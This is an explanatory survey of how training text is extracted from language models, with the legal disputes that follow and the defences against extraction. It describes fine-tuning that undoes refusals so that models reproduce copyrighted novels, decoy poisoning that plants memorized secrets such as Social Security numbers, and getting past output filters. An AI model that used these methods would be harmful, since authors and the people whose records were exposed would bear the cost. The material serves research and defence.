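*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to produce long verbatim excerpts when asked directly. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, in which Gemini readily complied. Google may have changed the service in the meantime, or Gemini may treat a request for an excerpt differently from a request to continue a story. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, a separate team at Carnegie Mellon University used a method called RECAP to reconstruct copyrighted text and tested it on models including Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

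Newer models have since superseded all of these, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have published a test of the same procedure on the successors.

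## Changing the model: fine-tuning access and poisoned training data

Most of the attacks so far varied the prompt and did not change the model. An attacker who can change the weights has more options. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads example prompts and replies and the company trains a copy of its model on them. The customer never sees the weights but can change how the model behaves. An attacker may also get text into the training data before the developer trains the model, then query the finished model.

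### Turning a chatbot back into a text completer

Nasr and colleagues used fine-tuning for their second attack on ChatGPT, after the repeated-word prompt. They wanted any training text they could get and had the same access as any paying customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained ChatGPT to continue text instead of answering it, which undid much of its chat training. Then they gave it random prompts or the real openings of passages and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. The output included pieces of *New York Times* articles. The paper's total of thousands of training examples covers both attacks, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed.

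An attack like this has to keep the fine-tuning data separate from the original training data. If someone fine-tunes a model on a news article and the model then recites it, they have only recovered what they put in. Cooper, who worked on the attack, stresses that only text from the earlier training counts. Cooper also points out that the fine-tuned model is no longer the one OpenAI offers to the public. The attack is therefore stronger evidence of what ChatGPT had memorized than of what someone could extract through the ordinary website.

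### Why refusals are easier to undo than memorization

Training mainly changes the behavior that its examples demonstrate. Chat training uses questions paired with good replies, so it teaches the model how to begin a reply and when to refuse. Those examples don't include, say, page 212 of a novel, so chat training does little to change how likely the model is to follow one line of that page with the next.

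Suppose a user asks a chat model to continue a memorized 50-token passage. The model starts with the passage's first token only 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise refuses. Once it has started, it gets each of the other 49 tokens right with a probability of 99 percent. The probability of the whole passage is

0.001 × 0.99^49 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,600. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the first token to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the result is

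0.9 × 0.99^49 ≈ 0.55

The model now produces the passage more than half the time, although the fine-tuning data contained none of it.

In practice, fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it never changes only the model's refusals, and it can damage some of what the model has memorized. But undoing a refusal can take very little data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cites earlier work in which ten adversarial examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

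### From plot summaries to pages of novels

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* trained its models to expand a plot summary into a full scene in a given author's style, rather than to continue text. A company selling writing software might choose the same task.

They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words, keeping the order of the sentences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original excerpts. To test a model, they gave it summaries of excerpts from a book left out of the fine-tuning data and generated 100 versions of each excerpt.

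The researchers used 81 test books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, so any text the models copied from those 51 books had to come from earlier training.

To score a book, the researchers used a measure called book memorization coverage, or bmc@k:

bmc@k = (words of the book that lie in a match of at least k words) / (words in the whole book)

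With k set to 5, a program finds every run of five or more consecutive words that appears in both the output and the book. It removes any part of a run that repeats five or more words of the prompt, and keeps what is left if it is at least five words long. It then pools the matches from all the outputs to calculate what share of the book they cover. If one output matches words 1 to 8 of a 100-word book and another matches words 6 to 15, the coverage is 15 percent.

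Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36 percent and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, its coverage of some books was above 80 percent. The next table gives results for seven of the books tested on the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after | Longest match in one output | Separate matches of over 20 words |
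|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

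The paper's abstract describes the best results as 85 to 90 percent of a book, with single matches of more than 460 words.

The attack doesn't require Murakami's novels. When the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, the coverage of each book was almost the same as before. The results were also similar when they fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels are in the public domain, so an attacker doesn't need copyrighted text for the fine-tuning.

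Fine-tuning on 5,736 machine-written stories worked much less well. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4 percent, and its longest match was 18 words. The researchers argue that training on familiar text reactivates other memorized text, and that the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training but not the synthetic stories. Another possibility is that Woolf's prose worked better because it resembles other published novels more than the synthetic stories do. The synthetic stories also had some effect on the other two models. Cooper notes that Gemini matched up to 64 words in a row after this training and DeepSeek up to 90.

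The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released both the base model and the chat version. The base model's coverage was as high as 92.0 percent, and its longest stretch was 2,680 words. The chat version's coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. One would expect this pattern if chat training had suppressed the memorized text without erasing it.

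To repeat the experiment, an attacker would need a fine-tuning account and a summary of every excerpt. The researchers describe their prompts as containing no actual book text, but they made each summary from the excerpt it was meant to recover. Their attacker therefore has the whole book, as a rights holder looking for evidence would. The experiment can't show what someone would recover with summaries from a study guide or from memory.

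### The dispute over five-word matches

In September 2026, Cooper published a note arguing that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text and that the longest matches are genuine, but disputes the claim that the models had memorized most of a book, because that claim rests on the coverage measure.

Five words are far fewer than the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in many novels. The published code also treats punctuation as a break between words, so "don't" counts as two. Some five-word matches therefore contain fewer than five real words.

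Pooling makes accidental matches more likely. With 100 versions of every excerpt, a model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. A phrase with a 1 percent chance of turning up by accident in one version has a 63 percent chance of turning up in at least one of 100. The program also compares each output with the whole book rather than just the summarized excerpt. This finds matches that would otherwise be missed, since 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book, but it also gives short phrases many more places to match.

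Cooper's second argument is that the summaries may have supplied some of the wording. In an invented example, a summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to be the book's wording. The summary doesn't contain five of those words in a row, so the program removes nothing and counts an eight-word match. The risk was greater for GPT-4o because its instructions, which are in the published code, told it to use every sentence of the summary in order and include every detail.

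Cooper also criticised the researchers for not testing books published after the models were trained and for not reporting costs. Cooper estimated that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, based on 810 million output tokens and about 625 million input tokens. The researchers had suggested that such output could substitute for the originals, and asked why anyone would comply with a paywall. But the estimate works out to about $140 per book for scattered fragments, which is far more than buying the book.

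The researchers' own breakdown of the matches supports much of this criticism. Cooper had complained that the paper didn't report match lengths. The version available in November 2026 does, assigning each covered word to the longest match that contains it.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, Murakami-trained models | Share of covered words, models trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
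| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Coverage averaged 48.54 percent for the Murakami-trained models. Only 5.6 percent of that coverage, or about 2.7 percent of a typical book, came from matches of at least 50 words. Matches of at least 20 words made up about 5.7 percent of a typical book. The usual minimum of 37 words falls between these two thresholds, so by that standard the models reproduced roughly 3 to 6 percent of a typical book. For the models trained on the same author, the range is about 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

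But the models had memorized a few books much more extensively than the average suggests. Matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline* for GPT-4o, and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For Gemini, they covered 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. Neither chance nor the summaries could plausibly produce so many long matches. By contrast, GPT-4o had a coverage of 47.2 percent for John Grisham's *The Client* without a single match of more than 20 words. The experiment therefore offers almost no good evidence that the model had memorized half of that book, although the coverage figure alone would suggest it.

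The long matches are weaker evidence of where the companies got the books. The researchers searched for the 50 longest matches from each book in two collections of web text totalling more than eight trillion tokens. When they required identical text, they failed to find about 90 percent of the matches longer than 150 words, but when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, they failed to find only about 13 percent. The models could therefore have learned many of the long passages from copies on the web. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirated collection.

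### Testing for chance and for leaked wording

The November version also contains two kinds of control experiment. One measures how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared each of the 30 books from the same-author tests with three unrelated books. On average, an unrelated book covered 0.90 percent of the book it was compared with. They then compared each of the 30 books with everything the fine-tuned models had written in response to summaries of the unrelated books. This is a fairer test because it involves 100 times as much text, and the average coverage was 11.10 percent.

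For the same 30 books, the real average was 35.24 percent, so chance matches of this kind could account for nearly a third of it, but not the rest. However, the models in this control had summaries of the wrong book, so the control can't detect wording that leaks from the right summary.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured how much each summary overlapped with its excerpt, for example in the share of names and other important words it contained, and compared this with the longest match that summary had produced. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09, so summaries that revealed more of the excerpt didn't lead to noticeably longer matches.

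This helps show that the long matches are real, which Cooper had already accepted. The dispute is about the short ones, and the experiment didn't measure coverage. It also compares summaries with one another, all produced from the same instructions. If every summary leaked about the same amount, coverage would rise for every excerpt and the correlation could still be zero.

The unmodified GPT-4o's results are some evidence against the leakage argument. It was given summaries of the right books, and its average coverage was only 7.36 percent, so a summary alone doesn't lead to many matches. But fine-tuning might make a model better at turning a summary into the likely wording of a novel. After GPT-4o was trained on the synthetic stories, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* tripled, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Much of that increase may have come from learning the task rather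 than from memorization.

Every fine-tuned model had a coverage of at least 19.59 percent for each of the 81 books, even those with hardly any long matches. This also suggests that a score of around 20 percent may be little evidence of memorization, though some of the short matches in those books could still be memorized.

The controls therefore address only part of Cooper's objection. They rule out chance as the main explanation for the high scores, but they don't show how much of the coverage comes from the summaries. Cooper proposed a test that would show this, using summaries of a book published after the models were trained.

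### Planting decoys around a secret

In the second kind of attack, the attacker acts before or during training. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models memorize a particular secret that the attacker had never seen, such as a Social Security number. The attacker knows the wording that comes before the secret and can add text to the training data. After training, the attacker can only query the model.

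If the training data contains "SSN number for Alice is" followed by the real number, the attacker adds 100 decoys that repeat the phrase with random numbers. The attacker wants the model to learn that the decoys are wrong, because simply training on them would make it less certain of the real number.

In the most powerful version, the attacker can change the training objective. A model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so training normally makes text more likely by reducing its loss. The attacker changes the quantity that training reduces to

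total loss = (loss on the real data) − α × (loss on the decoys)

where α controls the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, training now makes the decoys less likely. A model that had learned only that nine digits follow the phrase would treat the real number and the decoys alike. To make one likely and the others unlikely, it has to memorize the real number. In a test on the smallest GPT-2 model, the attack raised the probability of the real number from 7 to 92 percent.

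Few attackers can change a developer's training objective, so the researchers also tested one who can only contribute text. Training on a decoy text would shift the model's weights in some direction, and this attacker wants to shift them in the opposite direction. The attacker searches for a short string of tokens to put in front of the decoy so that ordinary training on the combined text has roughly that effect. The attacker can't see the target model's weights, so the search requires a substitute model with the same architecture.

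A third version applies to federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own private data and exchange only the changes to its weights. The attacker is one of ten participants and wants the others' secrets.

The researchers tested each version on nine language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 100 secrets. They counted how many secrets a single query would reveal with a probability above 50 percent, so two queries would reveal each of these secrets at least 75 percent of the time.

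| What the attacker controls | Secrets with a probability above 50%, range across models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0–1% |
| The training objective and some of the data | 99–100% |
| One of ten participants in federated learning | 83–100% |
| Some of the data only | 54–100% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 86 percent for the last attacker, but the detailed results show 54 to 76 percent for the six smaller models and 98 to 100 percent for the three Llama models. The attack also worked on models that process both images and text. With data access alone, it raised 83 to 90 percent of the secrets in a set of medical forms above the same threshold.

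More decoys didn't always help. In a test of the data-only attack on one secret, 50 decoys raised the secret's probability to 9 percent and 100 raised it to 44 percent, but 500 or 1,000 worked worse than 100. An attacker who can't see the training process would have to guess the right number.

The attacker needs a good deal of luck or inside knowledge, because the poisoned text has to enter the same training run as the secret, and the attacker has to know the victim's name and the exact format of the record. A customer whose messages go into the same training set as other customers' records might meet both conditions. If both conditions hold, the attacker can choose whose number to extract, and can recognise the number because the model gives the same answer repeatedly.

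The conditions also favoured memorization. The researchers inserted invented secrets into fairly small datasets, and in the tests without federated learning they trained each model for 20 passes over the data. This setup is closer to a company fine-tuning a model on its own records than to the original training of a large chatbot, where much of the text appears only once or a few times. In federated learning, the organiser may also detect the attack. Of four existing defences, two detected the malicious participant, and one of those did so without rejecting any honest participants.

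### The claim to get past differential privacy

Training with differential privacy caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. When Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model this way, it never produced the secret as its most likely answer. They then developed another way to find the secret, which they describe as bypassing differential privacy.

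This method needs an interface that returns the model's loss on text the attacker supplies. The attacker tries many candidate numbers and scores each one by how much the loss rises when a few digits change:

score = (average loss on nearby numbers − loss on the candidate) / (loss on the candidate)

If the model has memorized the real number, that number should have a low loss and its neighbours much higher losses, which gives the real number a high score. The attacker ranks the candidates by score and hopes to find the real number at the top.

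The researchers tested this on one secret and one small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using the version of the attack in which the attacker changes the training objective. In the next table, ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee, and an infinite value means no guarantee. The third column shows how many standard deviations the real number's score was above or below the decoys' average.

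| ε | Loss on held-out text | Score of the real number | Rank of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | first |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | first |

The real number ranked first only when ε was infinite. In those runs, the researchers used software for differentially private training but added too little noise to give any formal privacy guarantee. At an ε of 10 or 100, the real number scored below the average decoy, so its place in the top 100 is hardly a sign of success.

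The paper's more defensible point is that the noise added for privacy makes the model less useful. With an ε of 10, the model has a loss of 4.81, or a perplexity of about 123, compared with about 2 for the model with the least noise. A developer who wanted a useful model might reduce the noise until the guarantee disappeared, and this attack could then succeed. But these results come from one small model and one secret, so they can't show that every model trained with a meaningful guarantee would be useless.

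## Reproduction without an attack, and why courts ask how easy it is

A language model can reproduce passages of its training text even for users who aren't trying to extract them. OpenAI, which faces several copyright suits, argues that this almost never happens in ordinary use, and that its critics get long passages only by manipulating the model. To test this claim, researchers need to measure how often a model reproduces training text when no one is attacking it.

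### What models tend to reproduce

Barmina and colleagues distinguish what a model reproduces when someone tries to make it (its capability) from what it reproduces when nobody does (its propensity). They measured capability with known-prefix attacks on 1,000 training documents per corpus, and propensity with their four other settings, which range from no prompt to near-distribution sentences.

The researchers needed models whose whole training set is public, and chose three base models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3. Since the researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its collections, they had four pairings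 of model and corpus.

For each pairing and kind of prompt, they sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the entire corpus for matches. When the prompts were sentences or true openings, they sampled ten outputs per prompt. The table gives the range across the four pairings.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens | Prompts that led to such a match in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
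| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Near-distribution sentence | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| True opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% | not applicable |

Sentences led to far fewer long matches than true openings did, but having no prompt often led to more. To compare the two kinds of setting, Barmina and colleagues use a propensity score:

score = (rate without an attack) / (rate without an attack + rate with the attack)

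A score of 0.5 means the attack makes no difference. OLMo 3 produced long matches in 41.4 percent of outputs without a prompt and 9.0 percent with true openings, so its score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For sentences, the scores were between 0.035 and 0.220. The score doesn't show how much a model leaks, since two rates of 1 percent give the same score as two rates of 40 percent.

The 1.9 percent at the bottom of the range comes from checking DFM Decoder against Common Pile. Without a prompt, this model mostly wrote Danish, and 11 percent of the same outputs had a long match in Dynaword. Prompting it with a single English word raised its rate on Common Pile to 6.5 percent.

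A known-prefix attack on random documents probably does worse than no prompt because it steers the model towards documents it mostly hasn't memorized. A model that can start anywhere tends to start with something common. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs that OLMo 3 produced without a prompt, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's were licences and code. But repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain the difference. Even when only passages that occur once in the corpus are counted, Comma produced long matches in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1 percent for true openings.

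These results don't show what happens in a chat window. A chatbot's user can't start from an empty document, and Barmina and colleagues warn that chat training could change the rates in either direction. They also didn't test prompts that name a work without quoting it, which is what someone who wants the words of a song would type.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

The best-known figure for verbatim reproduction in real use comes from the lawsuit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which a New York court is hearing together with suits by other news publishers. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, OpenAI asks the judge to rule without a trial that its training was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT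 conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim matches, or about one per 830,000 conversations.

According to the same brief, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent. The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have divided by a larger total. The brief gives the longest matches as 29 and 43 words, and only the second would pass the usual 50-token test. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the rate at 0.00007 percent or less in a parallel case brought by book authors.

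Both sides also ran tests of their own. These are the results as OpenAI describes them:

| Who ran the test | What they did | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 random articles and collected over 68,000 replies | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
| Experts for three publishers | Sent over 250 million prompts, using unreleased models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

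The publishers dispute the sample of conversations. In a July motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, some after the court had ordered it to keep them, and replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations chosen for the sample. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized routine steps in a large lawsuit, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

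The publishers' allegations, if true, are a good reason to distrust the exact figure. People who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete their conversations. But even if the true rate were 100 times higher, regurgitation would still be rare, at about one conversation in 8,300.

The publishers also complain that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages. That matters for their case, but less for the study of memorization, because text that ChatGPT copies from a page it has just opened doesn't come from its weights.

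On November 2, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for the court to rule on fair use. They are pressing their claims about ChatGPT-style outputs only against Microsoft until the court decides on sanctions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

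### Why a low average can hide a complete copy

Even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't show whether a model can reproduce a particular work. The rate depends on what people ask for. Roughly,

average rate = (share of conversations that ask for a memorized text) × (chance that the model then reproduces it)

Suppose one conversation in ten million asks for the lyrics of a certain song, and the model always supplies them. Those conversations add only 0.00001 percentage points to the average, a twelfth of OpenAI's figure, even though anyone can get the lyrics by asking. The average can also be high when nobody is harmed, for example if a model often adds a standard software licence to the code it writes.

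A publisher who wants compensation for lost readers needs something like the average rate of reproduction, because the loss depends on how many people read the articles in ChatGPT instead of on the publisher's site. If one conversation in 830,000 contains a match, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 matches, most of them probably too short to replace an article. The average is almost useless to a songwriter who wants to know whether the model contains a particular song, because that requires the worst case for that song.

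The adversarial tests come closer to a worst case, but their averages can also hide a lot of copying. *The Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If close to 2.6 percent of all the articles the three publishers are suing over are affected, that is more than 150,000 articles. An average of 4.4 percent per article is also compatible with a few articles being reproduced in full.

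The two sides also disagree about which users count. The examples in *The Times*'s original complaint came from prompts containing the openings of its own articles, which is a known-prefix attack. OpenAI, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, calls this a misuse of its product and says people don't use ChatGPT that way. OpenAI is probably right about most users, but its argument is about typical use, while the complaint is partly about what GPT-4 contains.

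### The users that judges had in mind

Court rulings on copying often depend on who is trying to get the text and how much effort it takes, though judges don't call this a threat model.

An appeals court in New York considered how easily users could extract a book's text when it ruled in 2015 that Google could scan books and show short snippets in search results. The authors who sued had shown that searchers could piece together parts of a book from many snippets. The court still allowed the service because even "a large commitment of manpower" produced only scattered fragments, no more than 16 percent of a book. PPC Land reports that OpenAI now compares its own extraction figures with that 16 percent.

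The first two US rulings on whether training a language model on books is fair use came in June 2025, and both largely favoured the developers on that question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized the plaintiffs' books almost word for word. But Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the plaintiffs didn't claim that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. The ruling therefore covers an ordinary user of a filtered service, not someone who gets past the filters. A few months later, researchers did get past them and extracted whole novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though not the plaintiffs' books.

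The evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta* involved a much stronger attacker. Experts used adversarial prompts on Meta's Llama models and couldn't get more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that this was too little to matter.

That finding depends on whose books were at issue. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, but most of the first *Harry Potter* book. If J.K. Rowling had sued, the same experts using the same methods would have had very different results. Kadrey's loss on this point is therefore weak evidence about how much of other authors' work the model contains.

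The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and in November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though the lyrics were stored only as probabilities. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

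The court also considered how simple the prompts were when it decided who was responsible. OpenAI had argued that its users produce the outputs and should answer for them. The court disagreed, because a user who merely asks for a song's lyrics doesn't determine what the reply will say. A long adversarial prompt might have given OpenAI a better argument. The judgment was still open to appeal when the court announced it.

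A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. The two judgments rest on different facts. The London court found that the model didn't store the photographs, whereas GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the song lyrics.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

If a model's weights are legally a copy of a book, training the model infringed copyright, and so does every download of the weights, unless fair use or another exception applies. This holds even if nobody asks the model for the book. If the weights only contain information that can be used to produce the book, an output might infringe but the model itself probably wouldn't. Lemley and Cooper describe both possibilities and note that US courts had not yet decided between them. Some US judges have rejected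 the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data, but that claim doesn't depend on what the model has memorized.

US copyright law defines a copy as a physical object in which someone has fixed a work, and its drafters weren't thinking of a file that produces a novel in some runs and something else in others. The US Copyright Office considers weights fixed, so it treats anything they contain as a copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cites no court decision for this. They find little guidance in the law or past cases, and predict that judges will take a practical approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

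Cooper and Grimmelmann argue instead that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, whether or not anyone extracts it. One of their arguments is that raising the temperature makes a memorized passage less likely to appear in the output but doesn't change the weights, so it would be odd to say that the model now contains less of the work. They also think "adversarial" is too strong a word for extraction, since a user can't reliably extract a long passage that the model hasn't memorized.

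Cooper co-wrote both papers. One describes what a model contains and the other predicts what judges will do, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they would lead to different results for many books. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized about two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a realistic attacker could extract only about an eighth of it exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, which would cover the two-thirds, while a judge who asked whether extraction was straightforward might not count even the eighth.

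One problem with the practical approach is that, for a model behind a commercial service, the same weights could contain a copy before the company adds a filter but not afterward. A newly discovered jailbreak could also make a lawful model unlawful. Cooper and Grimmelmann's approach, however, could make a developer liable for text that nobody could recover in a lifetime of trying, even though such text can't cost an author any sales.

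The difference matters less for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove its filters and choose how it generates text, so a court would have to consider what is easy for that person. A model that can write out nearly a whole novel from a few words, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*, should count as a copy under either approach.

A finding that a model contains a copy wouldn't settle the fair use question. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, argues in *On Memorization* that an isolated passage doesn't compete with the book it comes from, and that courts have repeatedly allowed people to copy whole works for new purposes. This argument is reasonable for a model that yields scattered paragraphs, but much weaker for one that can write out an entire novel in order.

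### When a model contains personal data

A similar question arises in European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for this in Opinion 28/2024.

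A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any other information the person might have.

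This is close to the threat models that researchers use, which also consider the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. It is stricter than a test of ordinary use because it counts deliberate attacks that are reasonably likely. A figure like OpenAI's 24 matches in 20 million conversations would therefore not be enough to show that a model is anonymous. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT exposed personal information for about $200, so it would be hard to argue that nobody was reasonably likely to try it.

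An attack that requires the exact 200 tokens before somebody's phone number is a less clear case. Few strangers would have that text, but a former colleague with an old copy of the document might. The answer can also depend on how the developer releases the model, since a model that only a few employees can use on an internal system has fewer potential attackers than one with public weights.

A developer whose model fails the test has to treat the weights as personal data. People whose details the model has memorized may then be able to demand that the developer erase those details.

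## Deduplication, output filters and differential privacy

*Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) groups defences against extraction by whether developers apply them before, during or after training. Before training, developers can remove repeated text from the data. During training, they can add noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. After training, they can check the model's replies and block any that copy training text. Each method protects against only some attackers.

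### Removing repeated text

Text scraped from the web contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents.

To remove exact copies, they used a suffix array, the kind of sorted index that later sped up the search for extracted text. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so a program can read through the index once, find every repeated string of at least 50 tokens, and delete the extra copies. About 7 percent of C4's tokens were in such strings.

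Exact matching misses near-copies, such as airline advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. To find these, Lee and colleagues split each document into overlapping five-token strings and measured the similarity of two documents as

similarity = (strings that occur in both) / (strings that occur in either)

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program estimates similarity from short numerical signatures and compares only the likely matches in full.

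The team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.93 percent of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 were in a 50-token match with the training data. The rate was 0.14 percent after removing exact copies and 0.19 percent after removing near-copies. Training on the cleaned data didn't make the models worse at predicting new text, so this defence has little downside for a developer.

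The reduction is large because memorization rises much faster than repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee's models. The model trained without exact copies produced about one-twentieth as many distinct training sequences as the other.

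Deduplication reduces the amount of training text an attacker gets by sampling at random, and also makes that text harder to recognise. Kandpal and colleagues tested three of the rankings from the GPT-2 attack, and none did much better than chance on sequences that occurred only once in the training data.

### What deduplication leaves behind

An attacker who knows how a passage begins may be able to extract it even if it occurs only once in the training data, as in the earlier tests of GPT-Neo 1.3B. Making several passes over the data also undoes some of the benefit of deduplication, because it repeats every passage. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often the model reproduced training sequences.

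Near-copies are the other problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a small model on the books. They measured memorization with a membership test, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the training data contained | Test score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
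| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |

Shilov and colleagues found that models memorized ten versions of a sequence, each with four tokens changed, almost as well as ten exact copies. If the changes are evenly spaced, a program that looks for identical 50-token strings will usually miss these near-copies. Among the repeated sequences they examined in the Pile, almost 30 percent had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens. The memorization experiment measured membership rather than extraction, so it doesn't show how many of these sequences an attacker could recover.

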